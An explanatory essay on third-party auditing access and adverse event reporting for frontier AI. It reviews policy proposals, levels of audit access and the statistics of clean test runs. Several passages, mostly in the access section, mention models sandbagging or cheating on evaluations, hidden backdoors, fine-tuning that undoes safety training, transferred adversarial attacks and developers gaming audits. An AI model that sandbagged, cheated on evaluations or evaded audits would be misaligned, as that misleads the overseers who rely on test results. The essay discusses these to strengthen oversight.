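# Third-party auditing access and adverse event reporting as safeguards for frontier AI

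## What are third-party audits and adverse event reports, and what are they for?

Third-party auditing and adverse event reporting are two ways for a government to find out what artificial intelligence (AI) models do without relying on the developers' own claims. In a third-party audit, a party independent of the developer assesses the developer or one of its models against stated claims or requirements. Adverse event reporting is the structured collection of information about harms, failures and malfunctions linked to AI systems, by a body that can analyse the information and act on it. Finance, aviation and medicine have long used one or both. Proposals for AI mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

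### The information that governments lack

Companies that train frontier models know a great deal about them that outsiders cannot see, including what went into the training data, which tests staff ran before release, how the model scored and what users have done with it since. This gap between what developers know and what governments and the public know is usually called information asymmetry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a private auditing profession for AI companies, notes that published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders who want more must usually negotiate a private contract, and the developer then has a large say in what they test, when they test it and what they may publish.

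This leaves governments poorly placed to check developers' claims. If a developer states that its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent, an official with no special agreement can do little more than type questions into the public chatbot. According to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the result is that a few self-interested private actors know the risks, and legislators rely on the industry's expertise to regulate it.

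More openness from developers would close only part of the gap, because they lack some of the information themselves. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces which company in the supply chain holds which information. One of its examples is Duolingo Max, a language-learning application that used GPT-4, which OpenAI both developed and hosted. The maker of an application receives data on how people use it. The model's host also processes that data, but its customers expect it to respect their privacy. If a learner were harmed through using the application, a doctor or relative might know about it when neither company did. If a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, people can run it on their own hardware, and there may be no company able to monitor how they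 use it.

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that the most serious risks of advanced systems often emerge only after release, when private companies hold most of the information about how the systems perform. It draws a comparison with social media, where platforms weren't required to monitor or report harms systematically, and policymakers knew little about the harms until crises, such as damage to users' mental health, forced them to react.

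### What counts as a third-party audit

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audit design, describes the conventional types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, as a developer's internal safety team does before a release. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party to a contract with the company, or someone they hire, examines the product, typically to check that the company has kept to the contract. For example, a city buying a facial recognition system might check it for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes on the specific task of auditing the product, usually against existing standards.

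Some papers draw these lines differently, mostly because they disagree about whether an auditor paid by the developer counts as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which argues for a larger role for civil society in EU audits, reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer and classes audits by paid contractors, including the big accountancy firms, as second-party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired firm an "external" auditor and counts regulators, journalists and non-profit groups as third parties, so long as the company under audit did not hire them. *Outsider Oversight*, by contrast, notes that the work of journalists and academics, though valuable, does not conventionally count as auditing.

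The strict definition excludes work done under contract with the developer, which would rule out much of the outside work on frontier models that used non-public information. The broader definition is more useful because it requires independence but leaves open whether an auditor can stay independent of a developer that pays it, which is an empirical question. "External evaluator" is a broader term still, covering any outside body that tests a model, whether or not it is independent enough to count as an auditor.

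An audit also goes beyond testing by checking whether a developer's claims are true or its obligations are met. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems or of the organisations that run them, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. An evaluation might find that a model answers 70 out of 100 virology questions correctly, without setting a pass mark. An auditor starts with a developer's statement or a rule's requirement. For example, a developer might say that before release it tested the finished model with the safeguards switched off, and that the score fell below a limit the company had set for itself. The auditor then checks the dates and model version in the test logs, perhaps runs the questions again, and reports whether the statement is true.

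In a red-team exercise, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as a malicious or careless user might. One success shows that the model can fail, but a run of unsuccessful attempts is weaker evidence that it is safe, since the next attacker may be cleverer or more patient. Auditors can use red-teaming and evaluations as evidence, but they still need a standard to judge the system against, and a developer can set its own standard very low. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying its system. Verifying that claim would help nobody, so they want auditors to apply outside standards and industry best practice as well as checking the company's own claims.

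A government inspection also applies a standard, usually the law, but state officials carry it out under public authority. Brundage and colleagues would rather have private auditors do the examinations while governments help set the standards and enforce them after a violation. They argue that private firms can pay specialists better and expand faster than an agency can, and that dividing the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

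Auditing access is what an auditor may query, inspect or read, and it determines what the auditor can establish. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs, much as an ordinary user does. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal computations. Access can also include internal records and interviews with staff, which auditors need to check some claims, such as those about a developer's past actions, that can't be verified by querying the model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving third-party auditors privileged and secured access to private information so that they could assess developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness, but acknowledged that there were not yet established techniques for auditing AI systems.

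### Adverse events, near misses, vulnerabilities and serious incidents

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) traces the phrase "adverse event reporting" to medicine and public health. For example, a US system collects reports of possible vaccine side effects. Transport and workplace safety bodies call much the same activity "incident reporting", and writers on AI use both terms.

An adverse event in AI is a harm, failure or malfunction linked to an AI system in development or use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Another example would be a chatbot telling someone to take too many painkillers, and the person following the advice and vomiting all night.

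If a pharmacist had spotted the chatbot's wrong figure in time, the error would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The chatbot fails in the same way in both cases and the outcomes differ only by luck, so an investigator can learn as much from a near miss as from an injury.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. If the chatbot drops its limits on doses for anyone who claims to be a doctor, that is a vulnerability even if no one has tried it yet. Wei and Heim distinguish such conditions of a system, which they call issues or hazards, from incidents, which are events. Reports about the two also need different information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, explains that conventional security reporting assumes an attacker who exploits a weakness and an operator who is harmed, so the report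 needs details about the attacker. The painkiller case involved no attacker, so a useful report would describe the question, the answer and the injury.

"Serious incident" is a narrower, legal term from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the four outcomes it covers, whether a malfunction leads to them directly or indirectly: death or serious harm to a person's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment. If the wrong dose had killed the person who took it, the event could fall under the first category. The error the pharmacist caught would not, because the definition requires harm to have occurred.

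Organisations and researchers define "AI incident" differently and have not agreed on how to count incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term only for events that lead to harm and classes near misses as "AI hazards" (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). Wei and Heim use "incident" for both, as does the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is a single incident or many. Totals from different collections may therefore not be comparable, and a reporting system that accepts only realised harms would exclude the pharmacist's report.

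### How the two divide the work

An auditor starts with a claim or requirement and looks for evidence that bears on it, so an audit can verify only what somebody has thought to ask about. This is the right tool when a developer knows something and outsiders need to know whether its account is true. It is much less useful for finding a failure that neither the developer nor the auditor has imagined. Sidhu and colleagues make the general point that assessments before deployment test for anticipated failures in controlled settings, while real use brings users, attackers and purposes that the testers did not foresee. This limit has exceptions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their scope when they find something odd, and a good auditor will read the developer's file of user complaints.

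Adverse event reports start with a failure that someone has noticed. A nurse or a bank clerk can see that something has gone wrong without knowing how a model works or what its developer has promised, so reports can reveal failures nobody had thought to test for. But a report is only an allegation until someone checks it, and even a large number of reports does not show how often a failure occurs, because nobody reports the conversations that went well. Stanford HAI matched reports to the government's need to learn about the risks of AI models, and audits to its need to verify what the industry says about them. It argued that together the two could meet both needs without a drastic increase in the government's own capacity.

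Audits and adverse event reports can also prompt each other. Wei and Heim list an audit among the actions that can follow a report, and Brundage and colleagues propose that a serious incident trigger a new review of the developer. Suppose a developer states that its chatbot will never recommend more than the maximum dose on a medicine's label. Before release, its staff asked about 200 medicines, one question per conversation, and the model kept to the limit every time. Some months later, a nurse at a poison-control centre reports a call from a parent who gave a child too much paracetamol on the chatbot's advice. Two similar reports arrive from other cities, and an analyst at the reporting body notices that all three parents had been talking to the chatbot for more than an hour.

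The analyst cannot tell from three reports whether conversation length matters and cannot inspect the developer's records, so the reporting body asks for an audit. The auditor reads the test logs, sees that each test was a single question, and asks the model the same 200 questions at the end of long conversations. The limit fails in one conversation out of ten, as often for adults' medicines as for children's. The developer's claim was true under the conditions its staff had tested, but not in ordinary use.

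The reporting body now knows what to look for, so it can add a question about conversation length to its form and reread older reports about adults that it had attributed to user error. It can also ask about other companies' applications that run on the same model, which the three parents had no reason to mention.

Third-party audits and adverse event reporting entered the policy debate in 2023. That year, Stanford HAI argued for both in a summary of work that Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) later published in full, and a US federal advisory committee recommended adverse event reporting (NAIAC, 2025). The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. On the same day, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues reported in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* that the Act's requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk did not include access for independent third-party auditors or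 adverse event reporting by people other than the developers. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose systemic risk, and it requires developers of models in this category to report serious incidents themselves.

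## Who proposed these two safeguards, and on what grounds?

The fullest argument for pairing the two safeguards comes from Guha and colleagues, eleven scholars, most of them at Stanford. They circulated their article as a draft in 2023 and published it in *The George Washington Law Review* in December 2024. Legislators, companies and campaigners in the United States were proposing many kinds of AI regulation at the time, and the scholars set out to assess whether the main proposals could work if enacted. Their findings were mostly discouraging, but they identified the two safeguards as steps a government could usefully take while it still knew little about the risks.

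### Two tests and two ways to fail

In the article's terms, a proposal is technically feasible if engineers already have agreed methods for doing what it requires. Several proposals would make companies watermark AI output by hiding a signal in it that identifies it as machine-made, but researchers dispute whether anyone can do this reliably for text. A rule that every AI system must explain its predictions is less feasible still, because current methods work poorly on the most advanced models, researchers disagree about which methods are right, and a developer might have to switch to a less accurate model to comply.

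Institutional feasibility is whether the executive branch has the staff, expertise and authority to write and enforce a rule. Guha and colleagues point several times to a shortage of people, noting that fewer than one per cent of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. They do not consider political feasibility, meaning whether Congress would pass a rule, so a proposal can do well on both of their tests and still have no chance of becoming law.

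Even a feasible rule can fail. In AI safety, the "alignment problem" is the worry that a system will pursue an objective that differs from what people wanted. The authors apply the phrase to regulation, which they think goes wrong in two similar ways.

Regulatory mismatch occurs when compliance with a rule does not reduce the harm that prompted it. One of their examples is the 80 per cent rule, a US guideline under which a hiring method looks discriminatory if it selects a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the majority's rate. Suppose a screening program passes 50 of every 100 white applicants and 38 of every 100 black applicants. The ratio is 76 per cent, which is below the threshold. Companies commonly respond by deleting the data that correlate most strongly with race. If those data were also the best predictors of job performance, the program now meets the guideline but is less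 accurate for all applicants.

A value conflict is a clash between goals that the rule-maker holds at the same time. An agency needs to know people's race to check its programmes for racial bias, but US privacy law requires agencies to collect as little personal data as they can. After an executive order directed agencies to look for such disparities, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered them. Better drafting won't remove this conflict, because somebody still has to decide how much privacy to give up to learn more about bias.

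### What they found wrong with disclosure, registration and licensing

With public disclosure, the company does most of the work and the regulator only has to decide what should be published. Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure helps only if readers can understand the information, act on it and check it. US food labels fall short on checking. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped testing random samples of food against the labels, and in 1994 a congressional watchdog concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Disclosure can also backfire. In several studies, advisers who had declared a conflict of interest went on to give more biased advice, and their clients felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it.

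Under registration, a developer files details of a model with the government, usually before anyone may use it. Many proposals decide which models to cover by their size or the computing power used to train them. The authors object that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so a fixed threshold soon misses the models it was meant to cover. Companies also design products to stay under thresholds, as the chipmaker Nvidia did when it made a slower chip for the Chinese market in response to US export controls. A broad definition could cover too many models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held more than 120,000 when the article was written, and even a small fraction of these could overwhelm a registry. Paperwork could also slow down researchers working on open models, who produced much of what the public knew about large models.

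A licence goes further, because nobody may build or release the product without permission. The agency granting permission must know what counts as safe. Crash tests work for cars because engineers know how cars crash, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed use to test for. Developers also update models often, so the agency would have to decide which changes need a new application. The FDA had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024 and was still working out how to treat updates to these much narrower products. Licensing also tends to protect companies that can afford it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who asked the US Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023.

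Some of these objections are weaker against rules for frontier models. The worry about volume is serious for a registry of all AI but much less so for frontier models, since only a few exist at any time. A threshold that officials can revise would also stay useful longer than one fixed in a statute. The difficulty of saying in advance what a safe general-purpose model looks like is harder to avoid, and auditors face it too.

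### Why reporting and overseen audits came out ahead

Guha and colleagues offer US policymakers four recommendations:

- Concentrate on measures that reduce the information gap about emerging risks. Their example is adverse event reporting.
- Explore ways for institutions to oversee third-party audits.
- Resist the impulse to create a new super-agency for AI.
- Do not assume that non-governmental bodies can easily turn principles such as fairness into workable, neutral rules, and so settle the trade-offs between values.

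The argument for adverse event reporting is that it lets regulators learn more about AI's harms before they choose a rule. The harms that people attribute to AI range from buggy code to human extinction, and experts disagree fiercely about their relative size, so a rule chosen now is likely not to fit the harm. The FDA already does something like this for medical devices, whose manufacturers and importers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Guha and colleagues think governments would learn a lot about AI's relative harms from a similar system, though they add that some adverse events are much easier to detect than others.

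The authors argue more cautiously for audits. Audits can verify claims that disclosure leaves unchecked, but the authors find fault with each of the obvious candidates to conduct them. Government auditors would have too few experts for the number of systems. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that some bills would put in charge, lacks the technical staff for a full auditing programme, and Congress once let its funding lapse when it thought the agency had overreached. Private auditors could supply the staff, but evidence from other industries shows that auditors report less truthfully when the company they audit chooses and pays them.

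They propose combining the two, with private firms doing the audits and a public body supervising the firms. One possible model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after an accounting scandal brought down the energy company Enron. Firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets must register with the board, follow its auditing standards and let it inspect their work. Under this division of labour, the government does not have to examine every AI system itself. The division also explains why the recommendation is for oversight of audits and not simply for more audits.

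Guha and colleagues advise against a super-agency because many bodies already regulate AI in their own fields. The FDA oversees medical devices, the transport department oversees self-driving cars, and other agencies cover lending, housing, hiring and financial advice. A new agency would have to take over those powers or coordinate with every body that holds them, and Guha and colleagues find the record of similar reorganisations discouraging. Their argument is weaker for frontier models, because a model that answers medical questions in one application and writes code in another does not fall within any single agency's field. They also concede that scattered registries and databases would make wider trends harder to see.

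Their last recommendation complicates their second. Governments often ask technical standards bodies to write the standards that auditors apply, and these bodies work slowly. Two US agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but the first standard for it came in 1986, and the government did not start taking all ten prints from visitors at its airports until 2008. By one estimate, having one engineer take part costs more than $300,000 a year, which favours large companies. More fundamentally, a committee that defines "fair" for an audit is making a political choice, whatever its technical expertise.

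New York City, for example, required employers to obtain bias audits of automated hiring tools before there was a standard for those audits. It then delayed enforcement twice because so many people asked what an audit had to contain. The city eventually specified a measure close to the 80 per cent rule, which made the audits possible to carry out but also gave them the same weakness as the rule.

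Auditors can avoid the problem by checking whether a company follows its own internal controls, as they do for a common cybersecurity certification. This approach is quicker to set up and easier to adapt as the technology changes, but it lets the company choose its own standard. The problem barely arises for purely factual claims about frontier models, such as which tests a developer ran, because auditors can check those without defining fairness.

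### How much government capacity reporting needs

Guha and colleagues mention adverse event reporting under disclosure and registration, but it was not one of the four proposals they tested. The omission matters because several of the faults they found in other proposals also apply to adverse event reporting, and because much of its appeal comes from the claim that it needs little from government. Stanford HAI made that claim about the two safeguards together.

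A basic reporting system is certainly cheap. An agency can put a form on a website and collect reports without understanding how language models work. Legislators can support the system without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, as long as they agree that they want to find out.

The difficulties with adverse event reporting begin when somebody tries to use the reports. Suppose a nurse reports that a health application gave a patient dangerous advice. The form names the application, but the fault may lie in a model from another company, which may have replaced it since. Guha and colleagues point out that a regulator must be able to tell when several reports concern the same system, which developer to contact and whether the system is still in use. They conclude that registration provides the infrastructure reporting depends on. A reporting system therefore needs at least a basic version of registration,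 which they had just criticised, and the arguments about which models to include apply to it too.

The US government's experience suggests that even listing AI systems takes effort. A team of about thirty Stanford students spent more than a year compiling a list for federal agencies, whose officials had very different ideas of what AI was. An executive order in 2020 then required agencies to publish their own lists. At most half of the agencies with known uses of AI did so, and the border protection agency at first refused to classify its face-scanning system as AI. A duty to report incidents would lead to similar arguments about what counts as AI, and also about what counts as an incident.

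A reporting duty also needs someone willing to enforce it. Sponsors of US clinical trials must enter their results in a federal database or face penalties of up to thousands of dollars a day. In one sample, sponsors of almost 55 per cent of the trials had broken the reporting rules, and officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health had avoided punishing anyone. A voluntary system avoids the expense of enforcement, but developers can then keep known problems to themselves.

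The claim therefore holds only in comparison with licensing. Reporting takes less capacity because officials do not have to decide on every model before its release. It can start small and grow, and a government can learn something from a few hundred reports even if it misses thousands. But a system that identifies models, follows up serious cases and enforces the duty to report needs permanent staff with some technical skill, whom Guha and colleagues say the government lacks. Overseeing audits also takes considerable capacity. In 2022 the accounting board inspected more than 200 audit firms and reviewed over 800 of their audits.

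### The doubts about bioweapons

The article opens with a case for caution about AI and biological weapons that now seems dated. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported an exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. News coverage of the exercise helped prompt calls for licences and limits on open models.

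Guha and colleagues replied in their draft that the question was how much the chatbots added to what people could already find. They compared the chatbots' answers with Wikipedia, which offered substantially similar pointers. They also recalled the panic over synthetic biology around 2010, when people feared that amateurs would engineer viruses at home, a fear that did not come true. They thought a government concerned about weapons might do more good by inspecting laboratories and suppliers than by restricting language models. The published version keeps this passage almost unchanged.

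Models have changed a great deal since then. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it does not settle the 2023 argument, which was about students and other novices. It does mean that nobody can dismiss the risks of the newest models by comparing a 2023 chatbot with Wikipedia.

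Most of the argument for the two safeguards still holds despite this. The authors argued for collecting information because governments cannot yet measure the risk, and that reason applies whether the risk turns out to be small or large. Their practical objections to licensing also don't depend on the danger being small, since a standard is no easier to write for a more dangerous model.

As an engineered pandemic becomes a more credible danger, the balance changes between the two safeguards and the heavier measures that the authors wanted to postpone. Reporting works well for failures that happen often and do limited damage, because early cases give warning of later ones. An engineered pandemic might come with no early cases, so a government would have more need for checks before release. That strengthens the case for audits relative to reporting, and it makes some form of licence easier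 to justify despite its drawbacks. Guha and colleagues allow for this when they say that biosecurity risks could conceivably justify some restrictions on future versions of the most advanced models.

### From an article to a clause in a law

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) made the first detailed attempt to write both safeguards into legislation. On 1 December 2023, in the last days of negotiations over the EU's AI Act, it published a proposal meant to bridge the negotiators' positions. All commercial and well-resourced developers of foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) would register them in a public EU database and publish a report on each. Developers of "high-impact" models would have further duties, including third-party auditing access and adverse event reporting.

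The external auditing clause would have required these developers to give independent third-party auditors "sufficient model access". The AI Office, the EU body that was to supervise the rules, would approve the auditors and decide how much access was sufficient. According to a note to the clause, the Office should run a certification process to check that auditors were independent and qualified, and should set the level of access case by case after consulting the developer and the auditors. The certification process amounts to the public oversight of private auditors that Guha and colleagues had recommended.

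The adverse event clause is a single sentence that would require developers to report adverse events or other harms to a central government platform, and to provide ways for users and third parties to report. It contains no definition of an adverse event, no deadline and no instructions for officials on handling reports. The plan already included registration, so officials would have had a list of models to match the reports against.

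Stanford CRFM credits the text on auditing to the position of Spain, which was chairing the negotiations among the member states. It gives no such source for the clause on adverse event reporting by outsiders. In a later passage, it traces its focus on both subjects to the article by Guha and colleagues. As far as the proposal shows, then, the reporting clause came from the Stanford group's own research rather than from a government.

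The Stanford authors proposed replacing some of the heavier obligations that the European Parliament had wanted with internal red-teaming, third-party auditing and adverse event reporting, because they thought these three measures would increase understanding of the risks. They described the result as a potential common ground and said it was not their idea of ideal regulation. The two safeguards were part of a compromise in this proposal, though their supporters sometimes present them as the strict option that the EU turned down.

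Two weaknesses bear on how much the clauses would have achieved. The authors estimated the cost of nearly every item in the public report, usually as "minimal", but said they could not confidently estimate the cost of the duties for high-impact models. They expected the burden to be small compared with the cost of building such a model. That is plausible for the developer, but the comparison does not cover the cost to the AI Office.

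The other weakness is the definition of "high-impact". Stanford CRFM wanted to base it on demonstrated effects on society, such as the number of users or of applications built on the model, rather than on the computing power used in training. Guha and colleagues also object to compute thresholds. But a powerful new model would have no users on the day of its release, so an auditor's right of access might begin only after the model had spread.

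### Other endorsements, and how independent they are

The National AI Advisory Committee, a body of outside experts that advises the US president, recommended adverse event reporting in November 2023, shortly before the Stanford proposal. It argued on similar grounds that the government needs to monitor emerging risks from AI and lacks the means to do so. As an advisory body, the Committee could not itself require anyone to report.

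In October 2023 the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code encourages them to use independent external testing alongside their own, to help users and third parties find and report problems after release, and to share information about incidents with governments and others. Stanford CRFM names the code as one of its inspirations. The code's suggestions, such as paying rewards to people who discover flaws, would send outsiders' reports to the developer, while the Stanford clause would have sent them to a government platform.

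The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on information policy, asked the public about AI audits and similar measures in 2023 and received more than 1,400 comments. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024 recommended federal guidelines for auditors, independent evaluation of high-risk systems and a national database of adverse incidents. In 2025 an expert report on frontier AI commissioned by California's governor also supported third-party assessment and adverse event reporting.

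Many of the same people wrote these documents, so the consensus is narrower than it looks. Three of the Stanford proposal's five authors, Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho and Percy Liang, had also co-written the article with Guha, and the proposal thanks the article's two lead authors for discussions. Ho sat on the National AI Advisory Committee. One of the article's authors had drafted a guide to AI regulation that a working group of the Committee issued in July 2023, and the article reuses short passages from it. The article relies on *Outsider Oversight* for much of its discussion of auditors, and three of that paper's four authors also co-wrote the article. In California, Bommasani was a lead writer of the expert report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of Guha's co-authors, led it with two others.

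Because of these connections, the agreement of the Committee, the Stanford proposal and the California report with Guha and colleagues is much weaker confirmation than agreement from three unconnected groups would be. The connections don't make the argument wrong, and it isn't improper for specialists to advise several bodies at once. Committees and expert groups also have other members, who had to be persuaded.

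People outside this circle have also supported the safeguards, though they have backed audits more strongly than reporting by outsiders. Spain had put auditing access into its negotiating position. The US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework in September 2023 that included both audits and incident reporting, and Altman asked Congress to require independent audits. However, these supporters usually wanted the safeguards for a different purpose. Under the senators' framework, a company would have to report incidents and submit to audits by an oversight body to obtain and keep a licence. Guha and colleagues recommended reporting and audits subject to oversight, but warned against rushing into heavier regulation. Governments and companies that endorse the same two safeguards may therefore disagree about whether the findings should have any consequences.

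## How much access does an auditor of a frontier model need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited. Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a chatbot refuses a plain request for a bomb recipe. To check whether the developer tested the finished model before releasing it, an auditor needs access to the developer's files, because the evidence is there.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the public interface. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Google had argued in 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.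 Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They conclude that deeper access allows far more scrutiny, and that auditors should disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the results.

### What each kind of access can settle

An auditor using the public interface can check claims about how the product ordinarily behaves, such as that a chatbot declines to name a lethal dose when someone asks directly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. An auditor can easily query a model repeatedly, needs no theory of its inner workings, and gets evidence about the actual system. But the product usually contains more than the model. Separate programs called filters may block suspicious questions or answers, and Casper and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot study them apart from the model.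 If the chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter stopped the answer.

A developer can switch off the filters for an auditor and supply a version of the model without the training that teaches it to refuse. The auditor can then check a claim that the model would give a weapon-maker little help even if he got past every safeguard. Some developers also show auditors the model's reasoning, the text that many recent models write before they answer and that companies often hide from customers. This can help auditors detect whether a model is doing badly on a test on purpose. In 2025, METR, a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, used AI software to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming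 strategically, and also found many cases of cheating. Such access still can't establish what the model would do if someone retrained it.

To test whether a developer has removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to display it, an auditor needs to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This test matters most when the public can download the model's weights or pay to fine-tune it, since an attacker can then fine-tune it too.

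An auditor can fine-tune a model to test whether the developer removed an ability. If the ability comes back, the developer had not removed it. Failing to recover it is weaker evidence, because the auditor may have used too few examples or the wrong settings, and getting these right can take weeks or months. Fine-tuning also reveals little about whether the original model has a backdoor that makes it misbehave when a prompt contains a rare phrase.

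Access to a model's weights and internal computations makes it easier to find inputs that make the model fail. An auditor with this access can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer and try the most promising ones, while a tester using the public interface has to guess. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. Some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this calculation on an open model and trying the results on them.

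Internal access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Tests through the interface can only find examples of pandering or fail to find any. With internal access, an auditor can train a simple program to predict from the model's internal activity whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative. If the program fails, the model is probably not using that information. Success would be weaker evidence that the model panders, because a model can register a fact without acting on it. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that nobody had yet scaled a thorough analysis up to large models. Even an auditor with access to all of a model's weights can't establish that it will never deceive its users.

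To check claims about a developer's past conduct, such as that it removed images of child abuse from its training data, an auditor needs access to records, data and staff, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. They note that researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI also answered what METR calls an assurance checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. But an auditor can't easily check something that nobody wrote down, or know whether the developer has handed over every relevant file.

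These kinds of access can't be strictly ranked from least to most. A developer can show an auditor its test logs without sharing the model's weights, and the logs are more useful than the weights for checking a claim about past testing.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent sessions with a health chatbot, representative of real use, and sees no dangerous advice. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For *n* sessions without dangerous advice, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

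Here the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If people hold 10 million sessions a day with the chatbot, the result is compatible with 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but these tests can't distinguish zero from several thousand. More queries lower the bound slowly:

| Clean sessions | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
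| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would have to run as many sessions as the public does in three days. A person or program must also grade every answer, and if that grader misses half of the dangerous ones, each bound doubles.

The assumption that the tests represent real use is harder to meet. In the paracetamol example, ten times as many single-question tests would have tightened the bound but still missed the failures, which appeared only in long conversations. The calculation can't be used to estimate the risk from deliberate attacks, because an attacker doesn't pick sessions at random.

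With access to the developer's usage logs, the auditor can draw 3,000 real sessions at random. The bound on the failure rate stays at 0.1 per cent, but it now applies to what users experienced. Software could also scan all 10 million sessions and count the failures, though it would make mistakes and the scan would intrude on users' privacy.

With the filters off, the auditor can measure each of the chatbot's defences separately. Suppose the model alone gives dangerous advice in 1 per cent of sessions, and the filter catches all 3,000 dangerous answers in a test. The filter's miss rate is then below about 0.1 per cent, so the whole product fails in less than about 0.001 per cent of sessions. Showing this by testing the whole product would take 300,000 sessions without a failure. The auditor can get the 3,000 answers quickly by asking the unfiltered model for them, but the filter may catch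 requested answers more easily than those that arise by accident.

Access to the weights lets the auditor search for a failure. One failure is enough to refute a claim that the chatbot never gives dangerous advice, but if the auditor finds none, the search doesn't show how likely a failure is. Casper and colleagues note more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They hope that understanding a model's computations will one day let auditors predict its behaviour across whole classes of inputs.

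### Proposals since 2025

More recent proposals try to standardise how much an auditor should see. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI published the paper in which Brundage and colleagues proposed a private auditing profession. They define a frontier AI audit as including "deep, secure access to non-public information". They want audits to cover a developer's internal use of its models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the products it sells.

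Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which rank how much confidence an audit can give. They run from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. In Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), an interview about AVERI's plans, the risk of such deception is called the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them. Similarly, a developer that knows the audit questions in advance can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying flaw.

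AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI in general. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, this level roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, while the highest would be good enough to support a treaty. Agreeing to the baseline would therefore not commit a developer to opening its weights or files.

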